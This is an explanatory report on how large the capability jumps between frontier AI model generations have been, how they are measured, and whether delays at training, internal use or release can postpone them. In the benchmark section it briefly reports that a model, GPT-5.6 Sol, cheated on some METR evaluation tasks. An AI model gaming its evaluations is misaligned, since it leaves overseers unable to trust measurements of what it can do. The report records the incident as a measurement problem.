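# Capability jumps between frontier AI model generations, and whether policy can delay them

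## Model generations, capability jumps and the points where a delay can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such models can write text and software, answer scientific questions, and use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading models and release more capable flagship models every few months. Some releases are small improvements, while others add abilities that the previous model lacked. Since mid-2026, companies and governments have argued over whether anyone should or can slow these larger jumps.

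Whether a delay postpones the capability itself depends on when it happens. A company can delay a model before training it, before its own staff use it, or before releasing it to customers.

### From training to release

A developer first collects and cleans data, then uses it to pretrain the model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts it whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining therefore depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an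 assistant.

Developers then refine the base model in post-training. The central part is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, often maths or programming problems with checkable answers, and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* dates the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning to 2025. This shift matters for policy because a developer can now produce a new flagship model without a new pretraining run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A ban on new pretraining over that period would not have stopped those gains.

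Testing runs alongside training. Anthropic took snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in spring 2026, during training and evaluated several of them, according to the model's system card (the test report that accompanies it). Outside testers may get much less time. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some had only days with a model before release, where they once had weeks. Companies differ on whether outsiders finish their safety tests before or after most staff start using the model, according to answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025).

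Internal use begins when the developer's employees start using the model for their work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the most important tasks as AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that all this runs on. This stage usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). For Mythos Preview it lasted at least six weeks. Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first before internal use, and then gave staff access to an early version on 24 February.

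Release means making the model available to people outside the company, often in two steps. In a limited release, the developer admits a few customers or partners; Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group for defensive cybersecurity work. A general release opens the model to everyone, usually through an app or a paid programming interface. Some developers also publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model afterwards.

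### Generations and jumps

A model generation is a developer's new flagship model and its variants, such as smaller and cheaper versions. An update to an existing model does not count as a new generation. The distinction is blurry in practice because companies choose their own version numbers and several flagships can share a base model, as with OpenAI's models.

A capability jump is a gain between model generations that is larger than the recent trend predicts or crosses a threshold that matters in practice. A gain can meet either condition without the other, though people often conflate the two.

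Judging whether a gain is above trend requires a scale and a baseline. The usual scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher on it than GPT-5. If a developer's flagships had gained 8 points every six months, a gain of 9 in the next six months would be ordinary progress, and a gain of 20 would be a jump.

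Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Mythos Preview. It made its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and plotted the score of each successive flagship model against time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the second line began, so Anthropic's models were improving roughly two to four times as fast as before. The range is wide because the fit uses few models, and because few benchmarks are hard enough to place the newest one precisely. The evidence that improvement sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

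The threshold sense of a jump concerns what people can do with the model. Claude Opus 4.6, the flagship before Mythos Preview, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test version of the browser with some of its defences removed. It could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, which led Anthropic to restrict its release. Anthropic judged that the model could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In the threshold sense, Mythos Preview was therefore a jump for cybersecurity but, in Anthropic's judgement, not for automated research.

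Steady progress can also cross a threshold. Suppose successive models succeed at some attack 5%, 25%, 45% and 65% of the time. Each step is 20 percentage points, but at some point the model becomes worth using for an attacker. A policy that slows the average rate of progress would postpone that point without necessarily making any step smaller.

### The same three-month delay in different places

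Suppose a hypothetical developer starts pretraining a new model on 1 January, its staff begin using the model on 1 May, and customers get it on 1 August. On 1 May the developer also starts research for the successor, which would take twelve months using the old model. If the new model makes this research one and a half times as fast, the research takes eight months and ends on 1 January of the next year.

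Now a regulator, or the company itself, imposes a delay of three months.

| Where the delay falls | Pretraining starts | Internal use starts | Release | Research for the successor ends (next year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 January | 1 May | 1 August | 1 January |
| Release | 1 January | 1 May | 1 November | 1 January |
| Internal use | 1 January | 1 August | 1 November | 1 February |
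| Start of training | 1 April | 1 August | 1 November | 1 February, or 1 April if successor research also starts three months late |

Customers wait until November under all three delays, but the effects inside the company are very different. If the delay falls on release, staff have the new model to themselves for six months instead of three, and the successor still arrives on schedule. When the public gets the model, research for the next one is two months from completion. The successor might arrive sooner, because chips that would have served customers are free for research, though the company also loses revenue that helps pay for those chips.

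Delaying internal use by three months does delay the successor, but by less than three months. From May to August, the researchers keep using the old model and complete three months' worth of the work. The remaining nine months' worth takes six months with the new model, so they finish one month late. In general, if the new model speeds research up by a factor *s*, keeping it from researchers for *D* months sets the successor back by *D* × (1 − 1/*s*) months. A three-month delay therefore sets the successor back one month if *s* is 1.5 and two months if *s* is 3. The setback is small while models help researchers only modestly, and approaches the full length of the delay once models do most of the work.

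Only delaying the start of training postpones the point at which the model exists and its weights can be stolen. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that a company can withdraw a released model or stop using it internally, but once the model is trained, someone may steal the weights even if no one is using them. However, if researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, a run postponed from January to April may produce a better model than the January run would have. That would recover some of the lost time, and users may face a larger jump when the model arrives.

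In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat better than anything it had released. According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it, but staff were using it heavily for coding, other autonomous tasks and producing data. Withholding Model 2 therefore delays public access indefinitely without delaying Anthropic's own research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal use is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", because what a company does with its best model today shapes what it can release later. They also found that current rules impose most of their duties at release, which is too late to control this effect.

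Companies may hold back more models in this way in the future. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and some participants named pressures to release models, such as the need to earn money from them.

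A release delay can still be useful. It keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals for a while, and it withholds outputs that rivals could use to train cheaper imitations, a technique called distillation. It can also provide what AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls an "adaptation buffer", in which, for instance, security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything like it. These benefits come from limiting exposure to a capability that already exists. A delay in a single region has an even narrower effect. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines cases in which companies brought models to those markets late or not at all, so users there waited for models the companies already had.

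### Pauses, pacing and conditions

A pause halts some stage of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Companies can still use new models internally during a pause on release, and can keep existing models in service during a pause on training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader pause, which would temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute to run models for customers, leaving none for training.

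Pacing means limiting how fast capability rises without stopping the rise. Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when models above a given capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Delaying a model's release is not pacing under that definition, because the model already exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word more loosely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing means ensuring that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says it does not mean halting training.

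A condition is a test that the developer must pass before work goes on. A developer that can already show adequate safeguards goes straight ahead, while one that cannot may wait indefinitely. The companies' own safety policies contain such conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes provisions for halting development and deployment when a developer's safeguards are not enough to manage the risk. Lifland and colleagues suggest a numerical limit on the risk a company may cause, say, a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such a condition depends on reliable measurement, and competent assessors could disagree badly about whether a company's monthly risk is 0.8% or 3%. A set date is crude, but it avoids this problem because everyone can tell when it has arrived.

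Real proposals mix the three. In a statement the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws called for pacing with a condition for ending it. They asked companies to agree on a pacing framework and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

People had called for pauses since at least 2023, but in 2026 models began to do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the arithmetic above, *s* was rising, so what happens before release mattered more. Amodei's September call for a slowdown rested partly on this change. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international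 effort to build the tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. According to the letter, as quoted in Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Competition was a further obstacle. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July company leaders were coming to agree that progress might soon need slowing but that no company could risk slowing down alone. By then the US government had begun to restrict particular models, and some developers later held back models of their own.

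### What evidence there is

Benchmark records show how large past jumps were and whether progress has sped up, but not why. Experiments in which researchers vary one part of training at a time are better for finding causes, though few outsiders can afford to run them at frontier scale. The main source for the value of *s* is the companies' own records of how much their models help with research. These are the most direct figures available, but also the hardest for outsiders to check.

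Cases in which a developer or government held back a model show which stage was delayed and for how long, but not what would have happened otherwise. Evidence on the effects of chip limits and on the gap between leading and following developers helps estimate how soon someone else will reach a capability that one company has put off. The text of a proposed rule shows which stage it would delay if companies complied. Economic models estimate the effects of pauses, research lags and risk ceilings under stated assumptions, and are only as reliable as those assumptions. There is hardly any evidence on whether the time gained would make anyone safer, and the case that it would rests mostly on argument and expert judgement.

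## Benchmark records: how large the jumps have been

A single benchmark can measure progress only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100%. Frontier models now pass through the range in between within months. To compare models released years apart, researchers have to link many benchmarks or find a different kind of scale.

### How the two main scales work

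Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that one number, *C*, describes each model's capability. Two more describe each benchmark: its difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

which traces an S-shaped curve. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

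Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.2. A model at 140 on the ECI would score 12%, one at 150 50%, one at 160 88%, and one at 170 98%. Each model is 10 ECI points better than the one before, but the first two steps raise the benchmark score by 38 percentage points each and the last raises it by only 10. Something like this happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier and Claude Fable 5, released about six months later, scored 88%. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, which is a large gain but much less startling than the jump in score.

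Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates every other score when new results come in, so an old model's score can move by a point or two. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Because a general score can hide a jump in one field, Epoch publishes separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

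To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

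METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near two hours in length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most real work, the tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, so the result does not mean that GPT-5 could do half of anyone's two-hour jobs.

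### The acceleration of 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimated these rates from the 17 models that set a record, out of 149 dating from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The speed-up is more certain than its size or date. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

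A bend is only one way for progress to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested them on the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early part of the record, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

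On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted scores best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Only WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained models for WeirdML's tight constraints, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

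The three measures that accelerated mostly cover maths and programming, which developers target with reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less. On any single measure, several other upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. The data up to spring 2026 therefore support a speed-up, but do not show whether the new pace was steady or still rising.

Epoch AI revisited the question with data from 1 September 2026 and found that reasoning models improved linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. These rates differ from the earlier figures of 8.3 and 15.5 because Epoch sorted the models by type instead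 of by date and left out models from before 2023.

### Steps between particular models

The individual jumps have been very uneven, which the trend lines smooth over. The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores, except in the first row, which uses Epoch's earlier dataset.

| Step | Months between releases | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 | 7.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
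| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 13.9 | 23 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 22 |

The clearest jump is o1, which gained 14 points in seven months. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that would have taken more than two years. GPT-4 is harder to judge. Its measured gain over GPT-3.5 was ordinary for the twelve months it took, but GPT-3.5's score rests on few benchmarks and could be more than 10 points too high. GPT-4 then led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

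OpenAI's 8.7-point gain up to GPT-5.5 came slightly more slowly than the frontier's overall pace, so GPT-5.5 was not an above-trend jump. OpenAI also released several models in between, so its customers got the gain in steps. The same progress would have looked like a large jump if OpenAI had held back the intermediate versions.

### Whether the newest models are above the trend

No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between June and the end of August 2026. Epoch's trend line had reached 165 by then, so the frontier was slightly behind the trend. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch's and METR's data. The trend line stood at 168 on 12 November, and the new score was at the very top of Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. The line would not reach 174 until April 2027, so the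 model came about five months ahead of the trend.

Part of this lead may come from recalculation. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives that model 152 points, up from 150 in the September data, and lists 173 as the highest score for any model. Other scores hardly changed. Fable 5.2 would still be above the trend line if its score were a couple of points lower, but one model after a flat summer does not establish a faster trend.

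Starting from GPT-5 is one way to average over the flat spell and the jump. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the line in August 2025, and Epoch fixes its score at 150. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. That is faster than 14 a year, but ending the calculation on a new record raises the rate.

If progress has sped up again, the index may take a while to show it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in pace within two to three months. But their simulated data contained one clean break, and Epoch's interval for the date of the real 2024 break is 17 months wide.

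METR's series is of little use for the latest models because it has too few tasks long enough to test them. On Globaia's chart of METR's data, the frontier had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, with a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had expanded its task set to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. Just five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

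Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. According to Metavert, METR considered none of the three figures robust.

### What a 90-day delay is worth

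At 15.5 points a year, the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 equals about six months of frontier progress, and a 90-day delay equals about 4 points (15.5 × 90/365 = 3.8). Both estimates depend on the yearly rate.

| Assumed rate of progress | Points gained in 90 days | Time to gain 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a year (models without reasoning) | 1.5 | 16 months |
| 14 a year (Epoch's line, September 2026) | 3.5 | 7 months |
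| 15.5 a year (Epoch's earlier fit) | 3.8 | 6 months |
| 19 a year (GPT-5 to Fable 5.2) | 4.7 | 5 months |
| 29 a year (Anthropic alone since October 2025, as METR estimates) | 7.2 | 3 months |

The last row uses Anthropic's own version of the index, so its points are only roughly comparable with the others.

The frontier as a whole is probably gaining between 14 and 19 points a year, so a 90-day delay would hold back 3.5 to 5 points of progress. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8, so even a fully effective delay would be hard to detect in one model's score. Even with a 90-day delay, Fable 5.2 would still have been about two months ahead of the trend line.

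The conversion assumes that the whole frontier waits. If one company waits while its rivals carry on, the frontier loses at most that company's lead over them. If the company delays only the release of a model, the points measure the capability its customers go without.

### The objection to capability scales

The two series agree closely. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises 5 points in 130 days, and METR's measured doubling time is 129 days. This agreement may not confirm that both scales track something real.

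The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the agreement proves much less. It says a rate of progress only makes sense on a scale with equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown this for a capability point. We can usually tell from benchmarks which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but give different gaps.

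Time horizons are measured in hours, but it is unclear whether each added hour represents the same gain in capability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability rises in proportion to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, the gain was about 1.3. The same data look explosive when graphed on a linear scale and steady on a logarithmic one.

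The essay's more damaging argument is that the acceleration of 2024 may partly reflect a change in the benchmarks. Around that time, researchers published many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These tests separate models more sharply than older ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. If the index does not fully correct for the change, steady progress will look like a speed-up. METR's tasks also change in type. About the easiest quarter are very short software actions and most of the rest are longer projects, and the time-horizon trend bends at around the point where models moved from one group to the other. Both series could therefore show a false acceleration at the same time for the same reason. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change, shows no acceleration, which fits this account as well as it fits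 Epoch's. The essay's author admits that the case is far from conclusive.

The objection weakens comparisons of speed between years much more than it weakens conversions from points to months. Progress was twice as fast in 2025 as in 2023 only if a point represents the same gain in capability at 125 as at 155, and nobody can currently show that it does. If the scale is stretched around 150 to 160, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 grows, but so does the yearly rate over that range, so the two errors roughly cancel when the gap is divided by the rate.

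The o1 jump is probably real too. Even if the new benchmarks inflated its gain by half, the true gain would still be about 9 points in seven months, after OpenAI had gained fewer than 3 points in fourteen months. Settling the wider dispute would require tests that stayed the same for models from before and after 2024, and Epoch AI names the shortage of such tests as the main limitation of its analysis.

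### Whether forecasters saw the jumps coming

Some forecasters who follow AI closely underestimated how fast it would progress. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated from METR's figures for Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put progress about five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, according to Globaia, even the most bullish of the group's forecasters had put the chance of a pace that fast below 4%. The estimate rests on one evaluator's judgement of one company, so the forecasts may have been less wrong than they look.

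Specialists have also underestimated progress on narrower questions. One research team measured how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team's follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model scores near the top of the team's test, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

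Forecasts of benchmark scores can look worse than they are, because the S-shaped curve can turn a moderate error about timing into a huge error in the score. On the made-up benchmark described earlier, a model that arrives nine months sooner than expected can score nearly 40 percentage points more than expected. The timing error is what matters for policy, and nine months is still three times as long as a 90-day delay.

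Extending the ECI line seems to work better, at least over short periods. Fable 5.2 fell just inside Epoch's 90% range, but Epoch drew the line only about two months before the model appeared, so this was not a hard test. A straight line also doesn't show which release will bring a jump or which abilities will come with it.

The fast growth in time horizons may not last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Fable 5.2's score shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

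### Why the trends cannot show cause

Epoch dates each model by its release, so a withheld model can make progress look slower than it is. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February 2026, yet Epoch's September data contain no score for it. Epoch's index was flat over the summer, but by August Anthropic's staff were using the stronger, unreleased Model 2. The plateau may therefore reflect delayed releases rather than slower gains in capability.

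Even with perfect dates, benchmark scores would not show what caused the acceleration. Reasoning models arrived in the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning and a large increase in the compute models use while answering. Any of these changes could account for a bend in the trend in 2024, which is why Epoch AI calls its split between reasoning and other models imperfect.

Because o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, a new pretraining run cannot explain the 14-point gain between them. Several changes in post-training and in how the model uses compute to answer could have contributed, but the ECI scores don't show how much each mattered.

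## Training experiments: what produces a jump

Training o1 many times, changing one thing each time, would be the clearest way to learn why it beat GPT-4o by so much. Only frontier AI companies could afford to do that, and they publish little about such tests. Everyone else experiments on models thousands or millions of times smaller, or tries to infer the causes from published scores.

Both kinds of study usually express their results as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 1 unit of compute to reach a score that took the old method 5 units, its compute-equivalent gain is 5×. Researchers can then compare the effects of better algorithms, better datasets and more chips on the same scale.

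### More pretraining compute

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers add parameters, data and compute. They advised developers to increase the size of their models faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their formula for the loss is

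*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

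The original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. It found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values worse. The new values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

We can use these values to calculate how much ten times the compute lowers the loss. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Ten times the compute allows 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. The loss then falls by about 0.053, or 2.7%, to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token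 rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. A further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.035.

Nothing in this curve looks like a jump. Early GPT generations felt like jumps partly because the steps in compute were so big: about 100× each from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

Later work kept the broad picture but changed much of the detail. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Kaplan's team misjudged the balance between size and data because it used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period for every run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that correcting the balance gave a gain of between 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4× for one the size of Google's PaLM. Hoffmann's paper was also ambiguous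 about parameter counts, by up to 15.2%, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this barely affects its advice.

The formula also assumes that a model sees each token once, but developers often train on the same data several times, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. A new flagship model no longer needs more training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

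### Better algorithms and data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used records of hundreds of language models to estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, varied one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9×.

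That left most of the 22,000× unexplained, so the team tested whether some improvements become more valuable at larger scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. But a Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 gained from extra compute at the same rate as a modern one.

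Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360×. This was made up of 352× from the switch to Transformers, 3.7× from Hoffmann's rebalancing of size and data, and 2.6× from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total, and both grow with compute. Much of what looked like steady progress from many new ideas may therefore have come from two ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

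The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352× figure depends on extending a line over five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth 12.0× and the newest recipe 3.7×. Most of the data gain came from better filtering and larger scrapes of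 the web.

Together, the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data improved efficiency by 1.57× a year. That is about 15× over six years, less than the 44× that multiplying their separate gains would give. Patel and Han also warn that the experiment probably undervalues model improvements, because many of them prevent very large runs from breaking down but don't save compute in small ones.

Estimates for the real frontier are much higher than 1.57× a year, and much more uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts the yearly gain from algorithms and data, including post-training, at around 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. Followers can copy what leaders have learned, so catch-up progress could be 60× a year even if progress at the frontier is much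 slower.

### Reinforcement learning

Until recently, developers had no equivalent of Hoffmann's formula for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) looking for one. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and found that its success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

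gain so far = full gain / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*k*)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *M* is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. In one set of tests, *k* was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With *k* at 2, a model makes 20% of its eventual gain by half of *M*, 80% by twice *M* and 94% by four times *M*. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model rapidly, but the gains soon level off.

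Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. They also found that some design choices affect only how fast a model reaches its ceiling, while others change the ceiling. In a basic recipe, computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% of problems to 61%. A much larger base model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

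It is less clear how far these gains spread beyond the tasks a developer trains on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. How well early training predicted later results also depended on the subject and the training data.

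Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it has. They let models attempt each problem up to 1,024 times. In maths especially, training improved results on a single attempt but often reduced the number of problems solved across all 1,024. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, though, training raised one model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on single attempts and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of one trained model's answers used a strategy that its base model had not used in 16 tries at the same question, though some of those strategies might have appeared with more tries. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make rare successes more common, which still matters a great deal to someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt.

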